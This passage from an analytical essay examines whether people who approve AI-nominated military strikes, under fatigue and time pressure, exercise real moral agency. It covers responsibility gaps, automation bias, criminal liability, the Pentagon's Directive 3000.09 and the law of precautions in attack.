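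Only the first of these effects has direct experimental evidence involving AI, and that evidence concerns generosity and feelings of responsibility, not lasting distress. The Air Force could study all three by giving Griffin's questionnaire to people who review target nominations. The questionnaire asks people to describe the event, so researchers could also ask whether software proposed the target and whether the reviewer had been able to check it.

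AI could also reduce distress by changing what people see. *Bad, mad, and cooked* suggests that software could assess the damage after a strike, so that fewer people have to look at the bodies, or could divide disturbing images among a team. But a reviewer who never sees the aftermath is less likely to find out that the target was wrong, and may feel untroubled because of that.

### If operators stop suffering, have they stopped deciding?

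Suppose a unit adopts software like Maven and its reviewers become less distressed. A critic might conclude that they no longer make real decisions, reasoning that anyone who truly decides to kill a person understands how serious that is, that anyone who understands it will suffer, and that these reviewers do not suffer.

The second step is the weak one. Three-quarters of the people in Griffin's analysis who had been through a potentially injurious event had minimal symptoms, and surely some of them understood what had happened. One of Lee's interviewees says "I do not take life easily" but feels secure about killing insurgents, because it may save a soldier on the ground. He may be wrong about a particular strike, but he seems to have thought about killing. People who check the evidence, refuse doubtful targets and believe the strikes they did carry out were justified may have little to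 regret.

People can also suffer without deciding anything, so distress doesn't prove that someone made a decision. Another of Lee's interviewees, a sensor operator, watched a prisoner's beheading on his screen and recalls "being powerless to do anything about it". Blair, a Predator pilot, and House, a counsellor to drone crews, write that going through something yourself is quite different from watching someone you care about go through it.

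One reviewer's lack of distress is weak evidence about whether she really decides or approves without thinking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all reviewers really decide and half approve without thinking, and that lasting distress affects 5 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second. Learning that a particular reviewer has no distress would then raise the probability that she approves without thinking from 50 percent to only 51 percent. If thoughtless approval instead leaves people feeling powerless, so that 8 percent of that group become distressed, the same observation would lower the probability to about 49 percent.

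A change across a large unit is more informative. If distress falls from 5 percent to 1 percent among 1,000 reviewers, that is about 40 fewer cases, and somebody should find out why. The reviewers may have stopped paying attention, the software may have become more accurate, the shifts may be shorter, the commanders may be better, or the most distressed people may have left. The unit's health records can't separate these explanations, but checking whether reviewers still catch planted errors could at least test the first.

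The argument would be stronger if it were based on how people respond to a particular mistake. A reviewer who learns that he approved a strike on a family, and neither regrets it nor wants to know how it happened, is much more worrying than one who sleeps well after a month of sound decisions. Even so, the first reviewer might be hiding his feelings to protect his security clearance.

It would also be dangerous for an armed force to accept the argument that suffering proves human control is working, because commanders would then have a reason to leave the suffering untreated.

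## Whether the person who approves is a moral agent

If distress can't show whether a reviewer really decided, it is better to examine what she was able to do when she approved the strike. Moral agency is the capacity to recognise moral reasons, act on them and be answerable for the result. Nearly every adult has this capacity, but a reviewer may be unable to use it when judging a particular target because she is too tired to look properly, has too little time, or has no evidence beyond the software's label.

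### Being an agent, feeling like one and being held liable

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives a fairly standard list of conditions for responsibility. A person must know the particular facts surrounding her action, be able to decide freely, and be able to choose between suitable alternatives. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, uses a shorter list. The overseer must understand why harm is about to happen and how to prevent it, and her actions must contribute to the outcome.

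Someone reviewing target nominations is morally responsible for an approval only if she has knowledge, control and a real ability to refuse. She lacks knowledge if the file mislabels a school as a military base, and she lacks control if the missile launches before she answers. The ability to refuse is more a matter of degree. If every veto brings an angry phone call and no approval ever does, she can still refuse, but at some point the pressure excuses her for approving.

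Meeting these conditions is different from feeling in charge. Psychologists call that feeling the sense of agency, which *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* defines as the feeling of being the author of our actions and their consequences. A person can have it while pressing a button that isn't connected to anything.

Liability is different because an institution can assign it by rule. Armed forces already have rules that assign responsibility when a ship runs aground, and Kahn expects them to write similar ones for accidents with autonomous systems. Such a rule determines who must answer to a superior or a court, but it doesn't give a reviewer information or time that she lacked.

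### An argument that some approvals decide nothing

The worry about tired and hurried reviewers comes down to a short argument.

1. An approval expresses the approver's agency only if she could notice a reason against the strike and act on it.
2. A long watch or a large queue can remove that ability.
3. When it does, the approval expresses no judgment about that strike.

Under this argument, the reviewer is still a moral agent who can go home or complain to her supervisor. The argument is only about whether she decided on this strike.

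The first premise needs a small change. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible for an act even if they couldn't have done otherwise. To adapt his kind of example, suppose the veto button is broken and nobody knows. A reviewer studies the footage, sees men loading rockets and approves the strike. She couldn't have stopped it, but her approval fully expresses her judgment, because she would have pressed the veto if she had seen children. So the premise should be about how she would have responded to a reason, whether or not her response would have worked. She exercised her agency fully, even though the broken button made her useless as a safeguard.

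As for the second premise, people watching for rare signals usually start missing more of them within half an hour. Students approving simulated strikes were less accurate for much of their second hour. Officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each person on Lavender's list.

That evidence is stronger for queues than for long watches. Nobody can compare old and new satellite images of a building in 20 seconds, however hard they try. People on a long watch seem to keep more of their ability to judge, since those whose attention lapses can probably still assess a scene properly once they look at it. If a reviewer could have paid attention but didn't, that sounds more like negligence than an absence of agency.

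Suppose a commander tests software on 1,000 past nominations, finds that 990 were right, and tells his reviewers to approve everything. He has made a judgment about the software, and so has any reviewer who thinks about the policy and agrees with it. But if a strike then kills a family by mistake, no person decided that they were fighters, although somebody did decide to accept about ten mistakes in every thousand nominations.

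Some people will find that acceptable, because an artillery officer doesn't judge where each shell will land either. But an armed force that takes this view should stop describing each approval as a human decision about the target.

### The approver who would have agreed anyway

Suppose two reviewers each approve a strike on a truck that is carrying rockets. One opens the video and sees the rockets before approving. The other approves without opening it. He would have seen the rockets too if he had looked, so a defender of quick approvals could say that skipping the video made no difference.

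The second reviewer's approval was correct this time, but he would also have approved if the truck had been full of irrigation pipes. He is like a student who copies a correct answer he could have worked out himself. The first reviewer agrees with the software 99 times out of 100, but this is not a fault if she would have disagreed had the evidence been different.

A reviewer's agreement counts as a decision because the reviewer would have refused approval if the evidence had been against it. A log of approvals can't establish this, because it records only what the reviewer did in the cases that arose.

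### The approver who catches one error in ten

Suppose 20 of 200 nominations are wrong. One reviewer studies every file, but only one mistake in ten is detectable from the material she has, so she catches two. Her colleague picks 20 files at random, judges them all correctly using more evidence than she has, and approves the other 180 without examining them. He also catches two on average.

Their records look the same, since each lets 18 mistaken strikes go ahead, but she judged all 200 targets while he judged only 20. Her excuse for the 18 mistakes is that she lacked the evidence to catch them. He has no such excuse, unless somebody gave him only enough time to judge 20.

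A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer has stopped deciding. A supervisor could tell the two reviewers apart by planting obvious mistakes, such as a nomination whose photograph shows a playground. The first reviewer should catch nearly all of them, and the second about a tenth.

Agency is a matter of degree, at least for the first reviewer. Someone who would notice a playground but miss a subtle mismatch in phone records can respond to some reasons and not others. It seems fair to hold her answerable for the playground but excuse her for missing the mismatch.

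### The approver who accepted too long a shift

Suppose a reviewer volunteers for a 14-hour shift. She knows from experience that after ten hours she clicks through files without taking them in, and nobody would punish her for declining the shift. In the thirteenth hour she approves a strike on a house full of children. By then she could no longer take in what she was reviewing, so by the argument her approval expresses no judgment about that house.

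She is to blame anyway, as a driver who falls asleep at the wheel is to blame for setting off exhausted. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace her responsibility to an earlier moment when she did have knowledge, control and the ability to refuse.

But she did wrong by knowingly taking a serious risk, which is different from choosing to kill a family. A colleague who accepted the same shift and happened to see only sound nominations made the same choice.

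Tracing works only if the earlier choice meets the conditions. A reviewer whose commander orders her to stay on may have had no real chance to refuse. Others may not know the risk. The Predator crews in the 2005 study were all within the Air Force's flying limits, which they could reasonably have taken as official assurance that their hours were safe. And if attention to rare signals starts to fail within half an hour, almost every shift is in one sense too long, but it would be absurd to blame everyone who accepts a job. In most cases, responsibility probably traces past the reviewer to whoever sets the shifts, since that person has the authority to shorten them and can read the research.

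### When nobody seems to be responsible

Sometimes no one may be responsible for what a machine does. Matthias starts from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The manual matters because it gives the operator control by telling her what the machine will do.

Machines that learn break this arrangement, because they change their own rules after they leave the factory. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted it. Such lifts learn by trial and error, so some errors are inevitable even if the lifts are built correctly. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap, a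 class of machine actions that nobody controls enough to be fairly held responsible for.

One remedy is to have a person check the machine's output. Matthias considers this for software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, and points out that nobody would need the software if an expert were there to check every diagnosis. Targeting has the same problem, because checking Maven's work from scratch would take many of the analysts the software lets an army do without.

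Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies the problem to weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The programmers may have warned the buyers of the risk, and neither they nor the commander controls the choices the machine makes from its own experience. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but can't be held responsible for what they do.

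He thinks this makes the weapons unethical, because the least we owe an enemy is that somebody takes responsibility for the decision to kill him. He thinks requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but that faster combat will push armies to drop the requirement. He also suggests that a version of the problem can remain even when a human approves the shot. If a fighter pilot sees only icons that software has already sorted into friends and enemies, and the sorting is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible.

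One reply, from Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, is that the military chain of command already solves the problem by distributing responsibility. This seems right about many real failures. Before a bad nomination reaches a reviewer, other people have chosen the software, decided how many errors to tolerate and set the length of the queue, and each of them could have chosen differently. But distributing responsibility for a large wrong can leave each person with a share too small to seem worth punishing.

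In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This would give a bereaved family someone to confront, and give a general a strong reason to ask how well the software works before signing. But a promise to take the blame can't make someone guilty of an act she neither foresaw nor controlled, so the proposal does more to ensure that someone answers for the machine's acts than to resolve Sparrow's worry about unfair punishment.

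Simpson and Müller's *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) defends the use of such weapons on the same just-war assumptions that Sparrow makes, and denies that responsibility is the crucial moral question. This view has some intuitive support. If a weapon spared many bystanders whom soldiers would have killed, it would be strange to ban it only because nobody could be blamed for the remaining deaths.

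Current systems that nominate targets probably don't create a responsibility gap as deep as the one Sparrow describes. People still make many of the choices, and most of the failures described so far, from stale records to 20-second checks, trace back to some of those choices. Finding out who made them is usually harder, and armed forces rarely publish that information.

### When the blame falls on the nearest person

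The public may blame the person who approves before anyone has settled whether that person is a moral agent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, a human operator absorbs the blame for a crash, which protects the machine's reputation.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the core, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left, and the gauge the operators used instead misled them. A clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

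The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and handed control to the pilots, who then stalled the plane. Elish explains that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. By that definition the autopilot hadn't failed, so only the pilots could be said to have failed.

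The makers of a system that "only recommends" targets can similarly say that it did its job and that the error happened when a person approved the recommendation. *Who is controlling whom?* warns that when AI is used in security, the people who keep the final decision may become "moral scapegoats" for the software's mistakes.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning, and investigators had identified the cause, after months of inquiry, before the story became public. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of being blamed immediately after a widely publicised accident.

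Elish's idea of the crumple zone describes how people see an accident, and it is easy to overextend. A reviewer who had ten minutes, a clear photograph and a working veto can't escape blame just by calling herself a crumple zone. Whether the blame is fair still depends on what she knew and could do.

### Letting the machine carry the weight

Reviewers may also shift responsibility onto the machine in their own minds. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, calls this effect a moral buffer, the psychological distance that an interface or automated recommendation puts between people and their actions. It differs from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for switching off one's conscience to do something reprehensible. The buffer is part of the tool, and a decent person may never notice its effect, but the buffer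 can lead to disengagement.

One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but if its estimates keep proving right, an overworked doctor may start to feel that the computer decided to turn off life support. Cummings also describes a military program for planning missile strikes whose help feature is a cheerful cartoon dog.

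Cummings supports the idea with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people believed they were giving electric shocks to a stranger. About 70 percent refused when they could see him, compared with 35 percent when he was out of sight. These results are hard to apply to drones because the crews often see their targets for days, and no computer advised Milgram's participants. The Belgian study in which cadets felt less responsible when an AI advised them is more relevant.

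A moral buffer doesn't reduce anyone's actual responsibility, since the doctor still turned off the ventilator. But someone who feels that the machine has decided has less reason to look for its mistakes, and may approve without judging even when she has enough time to judge.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) that automated warfare could, over time, lead to "moral deskilling" of the military profession, even if a human stays on the loop. The idea goes back to Aristotle's view that people learn to judge well by practice. According to Dobos and colleagues, an ethical decision involves noticing which features of a situation matter, weighing them, reaching a conclusion and acting on it. A reviewer who receives only finished conclusions practises little of this. Rest, which would restore a tired reviewer's judgment, would not help a reviewer who had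 never developed it.

Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, considers the threat of moral deskilling real because soldiers normally acquire military virtues by repetition on the job. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, questions whether deskilling is the right concept for autonomous weapons but agrees that the issue is critically important.

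Ordinary skills do fade this way. Both junior pilots on Flight 447 had flown mostly in highly automated aircraft, and lack of practice may be one reason they didn't carry out a basic stall recovery. There is much less evidence that moral judgment fades similarly. None of the work discussed here has followed reviewers over several years to see whether they get worse at spotting an unlawful target without help. In a later paper, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), Vallor argues that technology could also strengthen moral skills, although market and cultural forces don't currently favour it. For example, software could show a reviewer what happened after her past approvals, which few analysts otherwise learn.

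### What people feel when a machine does the choosing

Psychologists have tried to measure how automation changes people's sense of agency. They can ask people directly, but people may give the answer they think is expected. An indirect method uses temporal binding, in which the gap between an action and its effect seems shorter when people move voluntarily than when their body makes the same movement involuntarily. Researchers therefore treat a longer estimate of the gap as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

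Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tried both methods on 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory who supervised a simulated aircraft. In the first condition, participants chose a new heading, set it and engaged it whenever another plane blocked the route. Software then took over these steps one at a time, until participants only watched in the last condition. After each manoeuvre, participants estimated how long the result had taken to appear. The real delay was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds.

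The estimates grew longer with each added step of automation, and participants gave lower ratings of how much they had caused the manoeuvre. The third condition is close to ratification, because the software chose and set the heading and the participant only pressed a button to engage it. Participants felt less agency in this condition than when they had chosen the heading themselves, although they pressed the same button.

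The study is small, and automation made no reliable difference to the estimates at the shortest delay. In the fully automatic condition, people had no button press to time, so they judged the gap from a light and a sound. Estimates and ratings correlated strongly within each person, at −0.84 on average, but each correlation used only four points. Any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly.

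Researchers also disagree about what the time estimates reflect. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets the result as a change in both how people perceive causes and how much agency they feel. If so, the participants may simply have recognised that the software was doing more of the task.

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found almost the opposite pattern. Their participants followed a moving target with a joystick while software helped to varying degrees. The sense of agency rose as the help increased, and began to fall only when automation exceeded 90 percent. One likely reason is that the help made people more successful while they kept moving the joystick, whereas Berberian's software took away participants' choices. People seem to feel in control partly because things are going well. Asking reviewers whether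 they feel in charge may therefore not show whether they are, because good software could make them feel that way even if they had stopped checking it.

Faas and colleagues tested how much choice people need by having 274 people watch a delivery drone go through ten critical situations and pick a response to each. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI left six, four, two or one of them available and greyed out the rest. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

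People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people with more options. They also felt they knew less and had caused less. People with two, four and six options felt about equally responsible. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes another experiment, in which the sense of agency rose more gradually as options increased. Across the groups, people rejected every available action in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone.

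A reviewer who sees one nomination and two buttons resembles the people who had only one available action, except that rejecting a nomination has an effect. The researchers also warn that designers could exploit the result by adding pseudo-choices. If a screen offered three missiles for the same house, a reviewer might feel responsible for choosing the missile without ever considering whether to hit the house.

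In *Only giving orders?*, where some actions gave another person a shock, people showed weaker temporal binding when they followed orders than when they chose freely. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reports that commanders also had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered someone to act than when they acted themselves. In a military chain of command, then, both the person who gives an order and the person who carries it out may feel that the act belongs partly to someone else.

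*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* compared civilians with junior cadets. Orders weakened binding in the civilians but made no reliable difference to the cadets, whose binding was already weak when they chose freely. The researchers suspect that the military environment weakened it, partly because civilians who thought they would suit military life didn't show the same pattern. But the researchers didn't test the cadets before enlistment, so the cadets may have differed from the civilians from the start.

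None of these experiments can establish whether a reviewer is a moral agent. A cadet who doesn't feel in control may still have every ability that responsibility requires. That feeling still matters, because people who think their choices make no difference may put less effort into them.

### Criminal liability for trusting a wrong machine

Criminal law relies on what the accused knew and intended, rather than on measurements of agency in milliseconds, which courts can't make. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, analyzes a case in which a drone identifies a car as an enemy military vehicle and prompts its operator for permission to fire. The operator agrees, and the car turns out to be civilian.

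The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. To be guilty of the war crime of attacking civilians, an operator must have known that the people were civilians and meant to attack them. An operator who believed a machine's wrong identification of them as combatants didn't know they were civilians or intend to attack civilians. Lawyers call this a mistake of fact. The mistake must be honest but doesn't have to be reasonable, although a court may doubt that a very unreasonable belief was honest.

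A reviewer who trusts the software completely is therefore safer from conviction than one who suspects an error and approves anyway. The scholar Tim McFarland has proposed counting wilful blindness as knowledge, which would cover an operator who strongly suspected the truth and deliberately avoided checking. The court has not adopted that view in any case, and Coco points out that such an operator could still lack the intent to attack civilians.

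Prosecutors would also struggle to prove the separate crime of causing clearly excessive civilian harm, because the accused must personally have judged the harm excessive. An operator whose screen showed no bystanders would not have made that judgment.

Other legal standards cover more cases. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, meaning that the accused foresaw the possibility of the result and accepted it. That could cover an operator who knew the software often made this kind of mistake. It might also cover the reviewer who volunteered for 14 hours, if a court agreed that what she foresaw at the start of the shift applies to what she did in the thirteenth hour. It wouldn't cover an operator whose trust in the software kept her from seeing any risk.

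A negligence standard would cover a person who approved without noticing the risk, if a reasonable person in her position would have noticed it. Some countries could write their war crimes laws this way. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider doing so, or even adopting strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind, with lighter sentences than for deliberate crimes.

Prosecuting commanders instead is difficult. A commander can be liable for failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but if the operator committed no crime because she made an honest mistake, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. A minority of scholars would count the unlawful act itself as the crime, whoever or whatever carried it out, but courts have not followed them.

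Coco hopes that tougher liability would make operators more careful. In an experiment from 2000 that both Coco and Cummings cite, people who had to justify their performance in a flight simulator made fewer automation-bias errors. Coco notes, however, that researchers dispute the general conclusion.

A reviewer with 20 seconds per target has little means to exercise care, so holding her strictly liable would write the moral crumple zone into law. Negligence is a fairer standard because it compares her with a reasonable person in the same circumstances, who might also have approved the strike. The offence would be of little use unless it also applied to whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough.

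## What law and policy mean by human control

Criminal law mostly applies after a strike has gone wrong. Many of the rules that apply beforehand call for human control or judgment over the use of force, though their wording differs. None of the main texts limits how long a reviewer may watch, how many nominations she may handle or how many mistakes she may miss.

### "Meaningful human control"

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from the premises that most people would find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding what is going on, isn't really in control. So from the start, campaigners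 meant "meaningful" to exclude approvals given without understanding.

Roff and Moyes argued that human control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and someone who is accountable. They didn't say how much information or time is enough.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more exact account of human control, with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts in its environment. If a truck turns out to carry irrigation pipes, the system should hold fire. This resembles the test of whether a reviewer would have refused had the evidence been different, but it applies to the whole system, so it doesn't matter whether the reviewer, a lawyer or a piece of software detects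 the pipes.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly blame her for its effects. The same person must do both, so the condition isn't met if only an engineer understands the system and only a general accepts the blame.

Tracking is a matter of degree. A system that would notice the pipes nine times in ten responds to reasons better than one that would notice them half the time. The two philosophers do not specify a minimum level of tracking.

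### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American phrase is slightly older and comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

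That rule covers what a weapon lets people do. A weapon with a clear display and a working veto could satisfy it even if a commander gave the operator 20 seconds per target. A separate rule requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war. The directive defines neither phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 version dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon, but the change means little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

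Human approval also determines whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find, identify and rank the candidates. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself, and most kinds need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon whose operator approves every candidate within two seconds could therefore avoid the senior review. A lawyer could object that this operator has not kept control of the decision, which the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires, but the directive includes no test for whether an operator has kept control.

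The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, and it permits weapons that choose their own targets if they pass the review or fall under an exemption. However, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

Parts of the directive could still help a tired reviewer. It counts human error and faulty human-machine interaction as causes of failure, and it requires realistic operational testing and trained operators. A test director could use those provisions to put reviewers through a ten-hour shift with planted mistakes. But no one has to run that test, and the directive requires only that failures fall to "acceptable levels", without giving a number.

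The directive's future is uncertain. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The order calls for AI that respects the chain of command, but doesn't mention human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version seems to have been published. The Department of War's list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 text after the start of June 2026.

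An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal says the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or revise such directives without Congress. Congress has, however, enacted a provision on notification when the Pentagon grants a waiver, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

### Whether the directive covers software like Maven

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It applies if an armed drone's own software points its operator to a truck. Maven would recommend the truck to a person, who might then send an aircraft that has no connection to the software. Maven on its own probably isn't a weapon system, even though the aircraft is.

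Lawmakers seem to read the directive that way too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee's plan to make the Pentagon write rules for AI that supports target development or recommends engagements. Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, called this a "big change", which suggests that the directive doesn't already cover such software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues for treating the software-driven chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions, which depend mainly on who judges the target.

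The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI apply beyond weapons, so they still cover Maven's users. Under them, personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but "appropriate" is just as vague here.

A Senate committee's bill would write the American phrase into law. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would require human supervision, ways to intervene, manual fallbacks, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also require a repository of failures and near misses. NOTUS complains that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would look like. The criticism is fair, because nearly all of these requirements are features of the machine. The records could still matter a great deal, since the US military couldn't establish whether AI had helped select the target of the strike that killed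 Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Liang thought the bill's prospects were uncertain in the summer.

Allied policies use similar words. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes "appropriate human oversight" from British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO's principles. Britain's wider framework refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", combining the campaigners' word "control" with the Pentagon's "appropriate".

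### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack regardless of the software used to plan it. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are not civilians or civilian objects. The United States and Israel never joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers this duty part of customary law, which binds every state. States commonly take "feasible" to mean practicable given the circumstances at the time, including military considerations.

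Planners and commanders bear this duty first. A reviewer shares it if her approval decides whether the attack happens. A related rule, which can also apply to the crew that fires, requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

Wrongly nominated targets posed a legal problem long before Maven. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had nominated the building, believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch such errors listed the embassy at its old address. A committee advising the prosecutor of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded that the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also considered prosecuting senior leaders inappropriate, because another agency had given them wrong information. But it said that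 commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets.

That last duty fits what reportedly happened at Minab better than any duty placed on the final approver. The protocol also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a school is not in military use, but a reviewer whose file lists the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility may have no doubt.

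### Two reviewers

The table applies each standard to an alert reviewer who gets 20 seconds per target and to a reviewer in the tenth hour of her shift who has no time limit.

| Standard | Alert, 20 seconds | Hour ten, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36's account | Fails if she can't understand the target in that time | Has time and information, but perhaps not a clear head |
| Tracking | Fails unless others have checked the target properly | Depends on how many wrong targets she and others would still catch |
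| Tracing | Can pass, through a commander who knows what the pace does | Can pass, through a commander who knows what the shift does |
| Directive 3000.09, if it applies | The design can pass; "appropriate care" is doubtful | The design can pass; "appropriate care" is unclear |
| Feasible precautions | Depends on whether more time was available | Depends on whether more checking was practicable |

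Precautions law gives the most useful answer for the first reviewer. If a missile is eight seconds from a ship, nobody can feasibly spend ten minutes checking it. But if the target is a man who will be at home all night, a 20-second check is hard to defend, and the main fault lies with whoever set the pace of review.

The second reviewer's case is harder to judge. Unlimited time lets her open the old photographs and ask a colleague, but it doesn't help with a detail she never notices. A rested reviewer nearby would make a second check feasible, but the commander has little reason to order one if nobody has measured what people miss in their tenth hour.

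Tracing can be satisfied in both cases even when reviewers approve wrong targets. A general who understands that 20-second reviews catch almost no errors, and accepts the blame, meets that condition. The bereaved would know whom to hold responsible, but only meeting the tracking condition would have prevented the strike.

The Air Force limits flying hours in its aviation rules, but the texts on human control contain no equivalent limit for the person approving targets.

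### What states have agreed about automation bias

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. Unlike the directive, it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It also names automation bias as a risk and says states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits, so that they can make informed judgments and reduce that risk.

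The declaration isn't binding, and training is a limited remedy. Among Kahn's cadets and the matched civilians, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed bad advice. Better training might well have helped the Patriot crews, whom the Army had taught to trust their system, but training can't give more time to a reviewer who has only 20 seconds.

The UN talks take place among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The United States and several allies have proposed that states take measures to reduce automation bias in operators. Draft texts have also called for limits on an autonomous weapon's targets, area of operation and operating time. The time limits would apply to the weapon rather than to the length of a person's shift.

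The drafts cover weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so they would largely exclude a system like Maven, in which a person gives the order. A treaty on those terms could even encourage armies to add a hurried human approval to an otherwise autonomous system so that it no longer counted as autonomous.

According to The Cove, 42 states jointly backed meaningful human control in September 2025 in the expert group that runs the talks. Australia was not among them. The group's mandate gave it two sessions in 2026 to finish its work before a review conference in November. The group operates by consensus, so one state can block a text that most of the others want. Any new treaty obligations agreed at the conference would bind only the states that accepted them.

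### At each strike, or before it

People who want human control over each strike can cite the law, which requires precautions for particular attacks. Circumstances also change in ways that no one can anticipate beforehand, such as when a child walks into the courtyard or a convoy turns away. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the directive's last update, told NOTUS that it would be useful for Congress to write into law that humans are central to decisions about force.

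The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof has argued that researchers should study the whole targeting process, because the last person in the chain often controls very little. A pilot on a preplanned mission, for example, may release a bomb on coordinates without being able to assess the target. The Congressional Research Service similarly explains that the American standard requires broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, but doesn't require anyone to control the weapon by hand.

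A simple example supports this view. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the mistakes, so 20 get through. A commander then raises the confidence the software needs before it nominates anyone, which leaves 600 nominations, 30 of them wrong. Even if reviewers now catch only 40 percent of the mistakes, 18 get through. The commander's change slightly more than offsets the halved catch rate, but it also removes 330 correct nominations. Commanders can also check results across many strikes, which no single reviewer can do.

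A higher confidence threshold removes only the mistakes to which the software assigns a low score. If every database lists a school as a barracks, the software may nominate it as a target with a high score. Upstream control also makes it easier for everyone to assume that someone else checked the target.

Much of the dispute comes from treating the reviewer's control and the commander's control as alternatives. Only someone who looks at the target shortly before the strike can respond to a child in the courtyard, and only a commander can make sure that this reviewer has a recent photograph, time to study it and a rested colleague to ask. A commander who withholds those things has already limited what the reviewer's approval can accomplish, and a standard that covers only the moment of approval does not account for that decision.

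## Which oversight designs have evidence behind them

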